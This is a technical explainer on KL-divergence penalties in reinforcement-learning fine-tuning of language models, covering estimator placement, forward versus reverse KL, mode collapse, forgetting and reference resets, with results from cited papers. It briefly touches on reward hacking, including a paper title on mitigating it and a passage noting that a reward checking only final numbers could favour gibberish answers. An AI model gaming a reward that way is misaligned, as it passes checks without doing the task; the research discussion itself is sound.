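The KL divergence over whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts the policy writes. But each token affects later contexts, and a loss computed separately for each token leaves out this effect. Tang and Munos show that such a loss gives only part of the gradient, even with $k_2$.

In the example, two of the messages begin with "balls". The policy starts with that word 80% of the time and the reference 30% of the time, so choosing it adds $\ln(0.8/0.3)$, or 0.98 nats, to the penalty. After "balls", the odds of another "balls" over "please" are much higher under the policy than under the reference, which adds a further 0.36 nats on average. When adjusting the first word, a per-token loss uses only the 0.98 nats, while the full gradient uses all 1.34. A program can get the full gradient by subtracting the $k_1$ values of each token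 and all later tokens from that token's reward.

How much these errors matter depends on how far the policy has moved. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and plotted the reward against the divergence from the reference. Using $k_1$ in the loss did worst, since it applied no penalty. Using $k_3$ in the loss and using the correct gradient produced similar curves. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal. This fits a result in Schulman's post that divergences of this family all look alike when two distributions are close.

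They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two started far apart. This time, $k_3$ in the loss barely reduced the reverse KL. The correct per-token gradient reduced it, and gradients for the whole text reduced it faster. The test had no task reward, so it shows how well each method reduces a large divergence, but not what happens when a reward favors increasing it.

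### A test of four configurations

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with a reward for correct answers and $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The policy sampled five answers to each problem, and the baseline for each answer was the average reward of the other four.

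| Configuration | Gradient of the reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Biased (zero on average) | Unstable |
| k3 in reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 in loss | Biased (forward KL per token) | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, and its stable runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. The paper is inconsistent about whether Qwen was stable at 0.1. With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient.

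The researchers compared the two stable configurations on two sets of maths problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen trained with $k_1$ in the reward had relative gains of 6.21% on the maths and 19.06% on the science over Qwen trained with $k_3$ in the loss. For Llama, the relative gains were 15.94% on the maths and 3.65% on the science. So the correct gradient helped in both areas, but the larger gain was in science for Qwen and in maths for Llama.

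Another experiment put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient for both $k_1$ and $k_3$. With Qwen at $\beta = 0.1$, all three configurations with an unbiased gradient beat the one with $k_3$ only in the loss. Using $k_1$ in the reward alone did best on maths, and using $k_3$ in both places did best on science.

These comparisons hold $\beta$ fixed, but the same $\beta$ applies a different penalty in each configuration. Lower coefficients gave better scores in both stable configurations, so $k_3$ in the loss may have scored lower partly because it constrained the policy more. Tang and Munos matched runs by divergence and found almost no difference between the two, but they measured performance during training, not on new subjects. Shah and colleagues examined the forward KL and the entropy of the trained policies and say that neither directly explains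 the gap. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't measure how close each configuration keeps the written working to human language.

### Answers from an older policy

These derivations all assume that the current policy wrote the samples. Large training systems often break this assumption by updating the policy several times on one big batch of answers, and some also generate answers while updating the policy. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that $k_3$ does not estimate either KL divergence on tokens from any source other than the current policy.

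Shah and colleagues tested this situation by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles, using answers from outdated policies. None of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient in this setting, but the pattern was the same. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, and unstable with the other two configurations or with no penalty.

The standard correction weights each sample by the importance ratio $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues noticed in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) that GRPO leaves this weight out of its KL term. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, applies the correction by using $w\,k_3$ in the loss.

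The weight does more than adjust for old samples. It depends on the current policy, so the software differentiates it too:

$$\nabla (w\,k_3) = w\,\big[(\rho - 1 - \ln \rho) + (1 - \rho)\big]\,\nabla \ln \pi = -\,w \ln \rho\;\nabla \ln \pi$$

The terms in $\rho$ cancel, leaving the per-token gradient of $k_1$ in the reward, times the weight. This holds even when the samples are fresh and $w$ equals 1.

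The cancellation also removes the problem that *DeepSeek-V3.2* emphasizes. When the policy gives a token far less probability than the reference does, the original gradient pushes that token up with an unbounded weight. For the sentence with a $\rho$ of 700, the factor on $\nabla \ln \pi$ is −699 without the correction and −6.6 with it. According to that paper, the noisy updates from such tokens accumulate, degrade the samples and make training unstable. The correction still works token by token, so it leaves out each word's effect on later contexts.

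Other papers use much the same gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an estimator called "k3+", which has the value of $k_3$ but the gradient of $k_2$. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses $k_2$ for models that don't write from left to right and so need a penalty on the whole text. For a whole text, $\rho$ is the exponential of the difference in log-probability summed over all the tokens, and a difference of 20 nats makes it about 500 million.

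### What a reported β means

A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the estimator and where it was placed. *SeRL* (2025) notes that GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss, while two other common algorithms, Reinforce++ and RLOO, put $k_1$ in the reward. Two papers that both report $\beta = 0.05$ may have penalized different directions of KL. If one of them put $k_1$ in the loss, it applied no penalty on average, so a finding that the penalty made no difference would only reflect how it was implemented.

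Measured divergence is a safer basis for comparing runs. A program can train on the wrong gradient and still report a correct KL value, as long as it computes the value from fresh samples with $k_1$ or $k_3$ and labels it as per token or per text.

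## Which direction of KL to penalize

A programmer can penalize either direction of the KL divergence, sometimes by accident. While the policy is close to the reference, the two directions have nearly the same value. Further away, reverse KL is large when the policy generates text that is improbable under the reference, and forward KL is large when the policy has stopped generating text that is common under the reference.

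Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between "I'd like the balls" and "could I have the balls?", and the policy writes only one of them. The reverse KL is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. The forward KL contains the term 0.5 × ln(0.5/0), so it is infinite.

Now suppose the reference gives some gibberish string a probability of one in a billion, and the policy writes it 1% of the time. That string adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹), or 0.16 nats, to the reverse KL. Ordinary text is slightly less likely under the policy than under the reference, which subtracts 0.01 and leaves a total of 0.15. The forward KL is only 0.01, because almost all of the reference's text is 99% as likely under the policy as under the reference.

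| Change in the policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts one of two equally common phrasings to 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Drops that phrasing entirely | 0.69 | Infinite |
| Writes a one-in-a-billion string 1% of the time | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Writes that string half the time | 9.67 | 0.69 |

Forward KL also barely depends on how unlikely the gibberish is under the reference model. If the string in the last row had a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the forward KL would still be 0.69, but the reverse KL would be about 114.

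### Supervised training as a forward penalty

Forward KL splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \ln \pi(y)$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the policy. The second, with its minus sign, is the average loss of supervised training on text sampled from the reference. So supervised training on those samples minimizes forward KL, and training on human text does the same with human usage as the reference. The mixed objectives that Lewis and colleagues and others used amount to a reward with a forward KL penalty, while the usual penalty in RLHF is reverse KL.

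The best policy under a forward penalty is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, the same formula that applies when $k_3$ is used in the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every output keeps at least $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of its reference probability, or about 2% at $\beta = 0.02$. A reverse penalty with the same coefficient can make an ordinary sentence up to 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than under the reference policy.

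The reverse penalty keeps any string with zero reference probability at zero. A forward penalty can give such a string positive probability if it earns the highest reward, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. This happened in the earlier example of mixed training, where "balls balls balls" rose to 70% although nobody in the dataset had written it.

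A developer can also choose the direction of the KL divergence between the policy and a fixed target. Maximizing reward with a reverse KL penalty is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where the target $\pi^*$ is the reference reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ instead gives supervised training on samples from $\pi^*$. By contrast, putting a forward penalty on the reward changes the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of a forward-penalized reward is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed target.

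### Learning from deliberately damaged answers

Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, fitted a reward in the forward direction for speech recognition and translation. They started with a target distribution around each human answer $y^*$:

$$q(y \mid y^*) \propto e^{r(y,\,y^*)/T}$$

The reward $r$ is minus the number of edits that separate $y$ from the human answer, and the temperature $T$ controls how widely the target distribution $q$ spreads. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of weight $T$ minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$, which only requires sampling outputs from $q$ and training on them with ordinary supervised updates. To sample an output, a program picks a number of edits and makes that many random changes to the human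 answer. At $T = 0$ it makes no changes, so the method becomes standard supervised training.

The method never samples from the model during training, so it avoids the problem that stopped REINFORCE from learning from a random start. On recordings of read sentences, it cut the error rate on individual speech sounds from 22.18% to 19.89% at $T = 0.9$, a temperature at which almost every training answer contained deliberate errors. On English-French translation, it raised average BLEU from 36.50 to 36.91 at $T = 0.85$. Higher temperatures gave worse results on both tasks.

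This target has no pretrained model in it, so the human answer is the only anchor. Replacing a word with a random one counts as one edit, the same as replacing it with a close synonym, so at high temperatures the model learns from many broken sentences. The translations probably stayed good because the unedited human answer is still the most likely output under $q$, and the system searched for likely outputs instead of sampling.

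### Matching a target that includes the pretrained model

In 2021 Khalifa and colleagues proposed a method that puts the pretrained model back into the target. If every text has to meet some requirement, such as containing no curse words, the target is

$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,b(y)$$

where $b(y)$ is 1 for texts that meet the requirement and 0 for the rest. Of all distributions that always meet it, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. The method also handles requirements on the whole distribution, for instance that half of all generated biographies be about women. No reward for a single text can express that.

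Programs can compute $p$ for a given text, up to a constant, but usually can't sample from it efficiently. They sample from the policy instead and weight each text:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\right]$$

This has the same form as REINFORCE with $p/\pi$ as the reward, but it doesn't maximize a reward. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) show that the weight depends on the policy and always averages 1, so there is nothing to maximize. They subtracted this average from each weight, using it as a baseline as in reinforcement learning. An update then makes a text more likely if the policy writes it less often than the target does, and less likely if the policy writes it too often. They report that the baseline made training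 more stable and helped the models satisfy the constraints.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extended the method to a whole family of divergences. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, and a target that gives every text some probability, the divergence is

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right)\right]$$

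Choosing $f(t) = t \ln t$ gives reverse KL, and $f(t) = -\ln t$ gives forward KL. Two other members are the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adds up the KL divergences of the two distributions from their average, and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In each case, training on a sampled text works as if its reward were $-f'(\pi/p)$. The table shows this effective reward, shifted so that it is zero when policy and target agree. (For total variation, zero is the midpoint of a jump.)

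| Divergence | Policy writes the text 1,000 times too rarely | Policy writes it 1,000 times too often |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +999 | −1.0 |
| Reverse KL | +6.9 | −6.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | +6.2 | −0.7 |
| Total variation | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The +999 reward under forward KL is a practical problem because the policy almost never samples the texts that receive it. Most updates include no such text, and the occasional update that does is enormous. Total variation gives small rewards, but they jump between positive and negative when the policy is close to the target, which also makes training noisy.

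Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on versions of GPT-2. One task rewarded positive sentiment with $\beta = 0.1$, so the reverse KL version was the same as ordinary training with a KL penalty. That version reached the highest reward and the lowest reverse KL from the target, but it did not reduce the other three divergences, and its texts were less varied. The other versions reduced all four. All four versions had the same target, so the loss of variety came from how training approached the target, not from the target itself.

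In another task, the model had to include a particular word in its text. The words ranged from "amazing", which appears in about one text in 1,000, to "Wikileaks", which appears in about eight in a million. The forward KL version performed worst, even when the researchers measured success by forward KL. They suspect that its noisy updates were the cause. Across the tasks, reverse KL tended to give high reward and low variety, forward KL tended to do the opposite, and Jensen–Shannon tended to fall between them. The ordering held on the sentiment task as the models grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

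Jensen–Shannon divergence might be less useful as a direct penalty on distance from the reference model. In the form Go and colleagues use, it never exceeds 2 ln 2, about 1.39, so a large enough reward would outweigh it however far the language had drifted.

### Does reverse KL cause mode collapse?

Textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", but the standard illustration depends on fitting a single bell curve, which can't have two peaks, to a distribution that does. Reverse KL is lowest when the curve sits on one peak, since a wider curve would put probability in the empty region between them. Forward KL is lowest when a wide curve covers both. When GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a flexible distribution, both directions recovered both peaks.

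They argue that mode collapse in reinforcement learning mostly comes from the target. For any two outputs, the best policy under a reverse penalty satisfies

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference gives two answers equal probability, their rewards differ by 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.001, the better answer becomes about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times more likely than the other. A policy that produced only that answer would be almost optimal.

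Answers with equal rewards keep their reference proportions, so lowering $\beta$ doesn't make the rarer one more likely relative to the other. When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, which answer is more likely depends on $\beta$. In the earlier example, "balls balls balls" and "I'd like the balls" are equally likely at $\beta = 2/\ln 7$, about 1.03, and below that value the repetitive phrase is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues predicted such a switch at 0.132 in a toy problem, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

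A forward penalty can also produce a concentrated target, but a far less extreme one than a reverse penalty with the same coefficient. For two equally common answers with rewards 0.1 apart and $\beta = 0.001$, it makes the better one about 200 times more likely, leaving the other with a probability of about 0.5%. So the direction matters more than the preprint's emphasis on reward scale and $\beta$ might suggest. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* does list the type of regularizer among the things that shape the target.

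The preprint's simplest language-model experiment only partly fits its theory. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. But with equal rewards, the best policy keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so collapsing to 1 is optimal only if the original model almost always produced 1. A run that collapsed to 2 moved away from the best policy. A more plausible explanation for that is chance during training, with a penalty too weak to reverse it.

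*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL for mode collapse, and proposes an approximation to forward KL computed within each group of sampled answers. Go's sentiment results partly support this view. But when Go and colleagues gave the policy enough capacity to represent the target exactly, training with reverse KL reduced variety at first and then restored it. Real networks may lack that capacity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that a model can repeat one valid answer by learning a single likely token at each position, but to produce all valid answers in the right proportions, it must coordinate its probabilities at every point where those answers diverge.

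Two other experiments suggest that changing the direction of the penalty doesn't fully solve the problem. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences in reasoning models trained with a reverse KL penalty. Under standard penalties, the models dropped some ways of reasoning and the forward KL rose well above the reverse. A penalty strong enough to keep the two divergences close also suppressed useful exploration. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared penalties on a small problem with several correct answers, where gradients could be computed exactly. Training with forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties either reduced accuracy or failed to preserve the reference model's mix of correct answers. A penalty computed only on correct answers did better.

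### Equal variety is a different goal from human usage

GX-Chen and colleagues fix the target by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the answers that score above a threshold and picks the one most likely under the reference, $z$. It then gives every good answer $y$ the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\,\big(\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

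The bonus for rare answers exactly offsets their lower reference probability, so the best policy makes all good answers equally likely. In the number experiment, many runs then produced 1s and 2s about equally often. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA gave an average of 4.14 distinct kinds of answer with a reverse penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The same algorithm without MARA averaged 3.88. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward result is clearly higher. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

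This is the wrong target for keeping a model close to human language. People use some acceptable phrasings more often than others, and the model should preserve the reference's proportions. MARA also removes the reference's influence among answers above the threshold. If a maths reward checks only the final number, the best policy gives a page of gibberish that ends in the right number the same probability as a clear solution. The objective doesn't prevent this, but training would rarely sample such a page at first, which may be enough protection in practice.

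### Forgetting under the two directions

The dispute about variety concerns the task a model is learning, and a related question is what happens to the abilities it already has. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse this with a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions, one for old behaviour and one for new. The ideal result keeps a share $\alpha$ of the old behaviour. The model has its own version of each component, with weight $w$ on the old one.

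For supervised training, they assume the data contains only new behaviour. If the components don't overlap, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_w) = \ln \frac{1}{1 - w} + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_{\text{new}})$$

Any weight $w$ on the old behaviour raises the loss, so training drives $w$ to zero even though the model contains a perfect copy of that behaviour. The same result provably holds for overlapping components.

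For reinforcement learning, they minimize the reverse KL from the model to the ideal mixture, and the best weight is then $\alpha$. Training also barely disturbs an old component that is already correct, as long as the new one is far away. Their bound on the disturbance shrinks with $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. At $\delta = 10$, that factor is about four in a million.

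This is weaker evidence for reverse KL than it seems, because the comparison changes both the direction of KL and the training target. The reinforcement learner's target already includes the old behaviour, while the supervised model never sees it. The paper also shows that with replay, which mixes old examples into the supervised data, the best $w$ equals the fraction of old examples. Forward KL on the ideal mixture would therefore also preserve a share $\alpha$. The theorems show that a model forgets what its objective leaves out, which doesn't establish that forward KL causes forgetting.

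InstructGPT fits this interpretation, because its forward anchor on pretraining text protected reading comprehension better than a larger reverse penalty on answers to customers' prompts did. The two-component model has no prompts, so it can't represent the difference between pretraining text and answers to prompts.

Replay also helps reverse KL by making sure that almost every batch contains some of the old behaviour. If only 1% of a model's outputs show the old behaviour, about 53% of batches of 64 samples contain none of it, and those updates behave as if it didn't exist. If old examples make up 10% of the samples and the rest come from the model, the share of such batches falls to about 0.06%. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan reweight the samples so that replay doesn't change the average gradient.

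### Matching the direction to the drift

Reverse KL prevents structural drift better than forward KL because it heavily penalizes text that is improbable under the reference, and broken sentences are extremely improbable. A forward KL anchor can also prevent broken sentences, as the mixed loss of Paulus and colleagues did for summaries, but not if the reward for them is high enough.

Penalizing forward KL better prevents the loss of ordinary phrasings. In the original example, a policy that always writes "I'd like the balls" has a reverse KL of only 0.36 nats but an infinite forward KL. A low reverse KL therefore doesn't limit drift as Sullivan and Koller measure it. The weight on the anchor still matters, since the negotiating agent that Zhao and colleagues trained with supervised updates still ended up with only five responses.

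Either direction of KL can catch a semantic error if the reference model is given the same input as the policy and assigns the right word a much higher probability than the wrong one. If the reference translates "enfant" as "child" 90% of the time and as "punk" once in a million, a policy that swaps those two probabilities has a KL of 12.3 nats in both directions. If the wrong word is nearly as likely as the right one under the reference, both penalties are small. The choice of direction makes little difference for pragmatic drift, because neither formula accounts for how a listener interprets the message.

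## Moving, narrowing or removing the reference

Both directions of KL tie the policy to a model from before the reward training, and that model may be bad at the task. If the reference solves a problem with probability $q$, the closest policy that always solves it keeps the reference's correct answers in their original proportions, drops the wrong ones, and is $\ln(1/q)$ nats away. The distance is 0.69 nats for a problem the reference solves half the time, and 13.8 nats for one it solves once in a million attempts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for always solving the second problem would be 1.38, which exceeds the reward.

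Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a fixed penalty. They tested it on chat, scored by a learned reward model, and on programming, scored by compiling and testing the code. With the fixed penalty, the divergence levelled off early and the reward stopped improving. Without a penalty, the reward rose at first, then collapsed as the divergence shot up.

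### Resetting the policy

One response is to let the policy drift and pull it back from time to time. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, do this with a running average of the policy's weights:

1. Make a second copy of the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, called $\bar\theta$.
2. After every update to the policy's weights $\theta$, set $\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1 - \eta)\,\theta$, with $\eta$ just below 1.
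3. Every $n$ updates, replace the policy's weights with $\bar\theta$.
4. Set $\bar\theta$ back to $\theta_0$ and continue training.

If the training algorithm uses a value function, a network that predicts the reward, the resets do not change it. This helps the policy recover quickly.

The first test used Lee and colleagues' translation game with larger translation models. English BLEU again measures drift, and German BLEU measures task success. The table gives averages over five runs.

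| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| First agent frozen | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Task reward only | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| With supervised updates | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| With KL penalty | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| With Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all of the gain in German with no net loss of English. The comparison slightly favors it, though, because the KL penalty's reference was a language model that never saw the French, a weakness shared by Lee's fluency score. The final scores also came only 4,000 updates after the second reset, so drift had little time to build up again.

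In the second test, a small GPT-2 model continued film reviews in a positive tone. The final sentiment score was 0.611 with Elastic Reset and 0.596 with PPO and an ordinary KL penalty. Perplexity on real reviews was 33.32 and 33.45, respectively. Both gaps are within the reported error, but over the whole run the model drifted less with Elastic Reset at each level of reward. Even without a KL penalty, Elastic Reset matched the best results of PPO with a KL penalty.

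The largest test used LLaMA-7B, trained to answer technical questions from Stack Exchange. Both versions had a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.02$. HumanEval is a set of programming problems not used in training.

| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity on human answers | HumanEval solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
| PPO | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| PPO with Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

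The drop on HumanEval under PPO is only about five of its 164 problems, so the table is stronger evidence that the method reduces drift than that it preserves coding skill. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose when to reset by watching for signs of overfitting, and they say the method is sensitive to that choice.

It is less clear why the method works. With $\eta = 0.99$, the value used in the translation game, each update shrinks the pretrained weights' share of the average by 1%. After the 23,000 updates between resets, that share would be about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a reset would only move the policy to an average of its last few hundred versions. Averaging can smooth out noise from recent updates, which may explain some of the recovery. But if the pretrained weights' share becomes that small, step 4 should make no difference by the next reset, yet the researchers got worse results without it in the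 film-review test. Perhaps their program updated the average less often than the paper describes.

### Resetting the reference

A developer can also do the opposite, leaving the policy where it is and replacing the reference with a recent copy of it. This allows more drift, where Elastic Reset reduces it. If training reaches the best policy before each replacement, the policy after $i$ rounds is

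$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. This is the best policy for a penalty of $\beta/i$ that never moved. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta = 1$, the probability of "balls balls balls" is 0.37 after the first round, 0.71 after the second and 0.90 after the third. Each round has a proper KL penalty, yet the series of rounds has no limit on its total drift.

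*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two ways of reaching the same formula. Lowering the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ while keeping the original reference clearly improved on a constant $\beta$, but replacing the reference worked even better. The paper attributes this to the new reference holding the policy near a region where the reward model proved good in the previous round, which a weaker pull toward the original model doesn't do.

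For reasoning models, the best-known version is NVIDIA's ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because divergence from the fixed reference accumulates until it dominates the objective. ProRL replaces the reference and clears the optimizer's record of past gradients.

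*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes eight successive runs of this kind at NVIDIA. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write out its reasoning, and trained it on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and, later, instruction following. The penalty coefficient was only 0.0001. Toward the end of the first run, scores became unstable, and continuing the run caused a sharp drop on programming problems. After a reset with the same settings, scores rose again. This comparison supports resetting, but the reset both replaced the reference and cleared the optimizer, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Later resets often coincided with new data, a changed reward or more sampled answers.

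The third run ended when answers suddenly became longer, mainly because the model was repeating itself and failing to stop. The researchers responded by penalizing answers that didn't end properly. A tiny KL penalty against a reference that had also moved evidently didn't prevent this kind of drift.

Ma and colleagues move the anchor with every answer. They ask the original model to correct what the policy wrote, changing as little as possible, and then train the policy to produce the corrected version. On four sets of coding problems, a model trained this way scored 30.8% higher on average, in relative terms, than one trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. But the method discards any correction that doesn't raise the task reward, so when the reward comes from running code, a correction that only fixes the English in a comment has no effect on training.

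### Relaxing the penalty where the reference is unsure

A policy may need to depart from the reference at only a few points in an answer. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this with an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model that did addition one step at a time. They first taught it to add numbers of up to $N$ digits, then used reinforcement learning on slightly longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum.

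Most of the failures came from what they call critical tokens. At these points the model had to process an extra digit, and it tended to carry on as if the number were shorter. A mistake there always led to a wrong sum. The pretrained model was also less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, so the researchers scaled the penalty by its certainty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi}\!\left[J(s)^{\kappa} \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right], \qquad J(s) = 1 - \frac{H(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s))}{H_{\max}}$$

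Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token and $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible entropy. If the reference is completely certain, $J$ is 1 and the full penalty applies. With a certainty of 0.87 and an exponent $\kappa$ of 10, the penalty falls to a quarter of its full value.

When the model had learned seven-digit sums and moved on to eight digits, the scaled penalty clearly beat the ordinary one. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens kept falling back to its starting value. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling doesn't help when the reference is confident and wrong. The result also comes from one small model on one artificial task.

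In ordinary prose, a language model is often uncertain because several words would fit. The weighting would therefore constrain grammar most, since usually only one continuation fits there, and the choice of content words least, even though semantic drift such as "punk" for "child" happens in those words.

### Penalizing only the correct answers

Another way to narrow the penalty is to stop protecting the reference's mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* splits the forward KL into three parts. Let $Z$ be the probability of a correct answer, and let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be a policy's distributions over correct and incorrect answers:

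$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(Z_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, Z) + Z_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+ \,\|\, \pi^+) + (1 - Z_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^- \,\|\, \pi^-)$$

The first part compares the policy's probability of success with the reference's, so it penalizes the policy for getting better at the task. The last part pushes the policy to make the same kinds of mistakes as the reference. The paper's method, Correctness-Conditioned KL (CoKL), penalizes only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+ \,\|\, \pi^+)$. The optimal policy under CoKL is always correct and keeps the reference's correct answers in their original proportions.

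A penalty on the whole distribution can't reach that policy in either direction. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a reference that succeeds with probability $q$, the best success rates are

$$Z_{\text{reverse}} = \frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - q + q\,e^{1/\beta}}, \qquad Z_{\text{forward}} = \frac{1 - \beta + \sqrt{(1 - \beta)^2 + 4\beta q}}{2}$$

Both are below 1 whenever the reference is imperfect, but the loss is often small:

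| β | q = 1%, reverse | q = 1%, forward | q = 50%, reverse | q = 50%, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | over 99.99% | 98.0% | over 99.99% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90.1% | over 99.99% | 95.2% |
| 0.3 | 22.1% | 70.4% | 96.6% | 87.2% |

An ordinary reverse KL penalty has almost no effect on the accuracy of the best policy at the coefficients used for reasoning models, which are often 0.01 or less. The theorem is correct, but it explains little of the difficulty in training, where a policy may stop far short of the optimum.

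The researchers also tested CoKL on Qwen3 models trained first on maths and then on general chat. Each cell in the table gives a maths figure, then a chat figure. For maths, 100 means the score did not fall during the chat stage, and 0 means it fell as much as in a run with no KL penalty. For chat, 100 is the score of the run with no penalty.

| Penalty during chat training | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
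|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68, 85 | 26, 102 | −340, 78 |
| Forward KL | 71, 93 | 73, 98 | 45, 102 |
| Supervised training on correct reference answers | 74, 95 | 73, 98 | 43, 104 |
| CoKL | 72, 101 | 75, 101 | 46, 104 |

CoKL has the best average of the two scores at every size, but its lead over supervised training on correct answers is small. That simpler method shares the half of CoKL's loss that raises the probability of stored correct answers to maths problems. Without that half, maths retention in the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 75 to 4. Most of the protection therefore comes from replaying old answers, as with the supervised updates of earlier systems. The score of −340 means the reverse penalty did worse than no penalty, though the scale exaggerates the harm if the unpenalized run forgot little.

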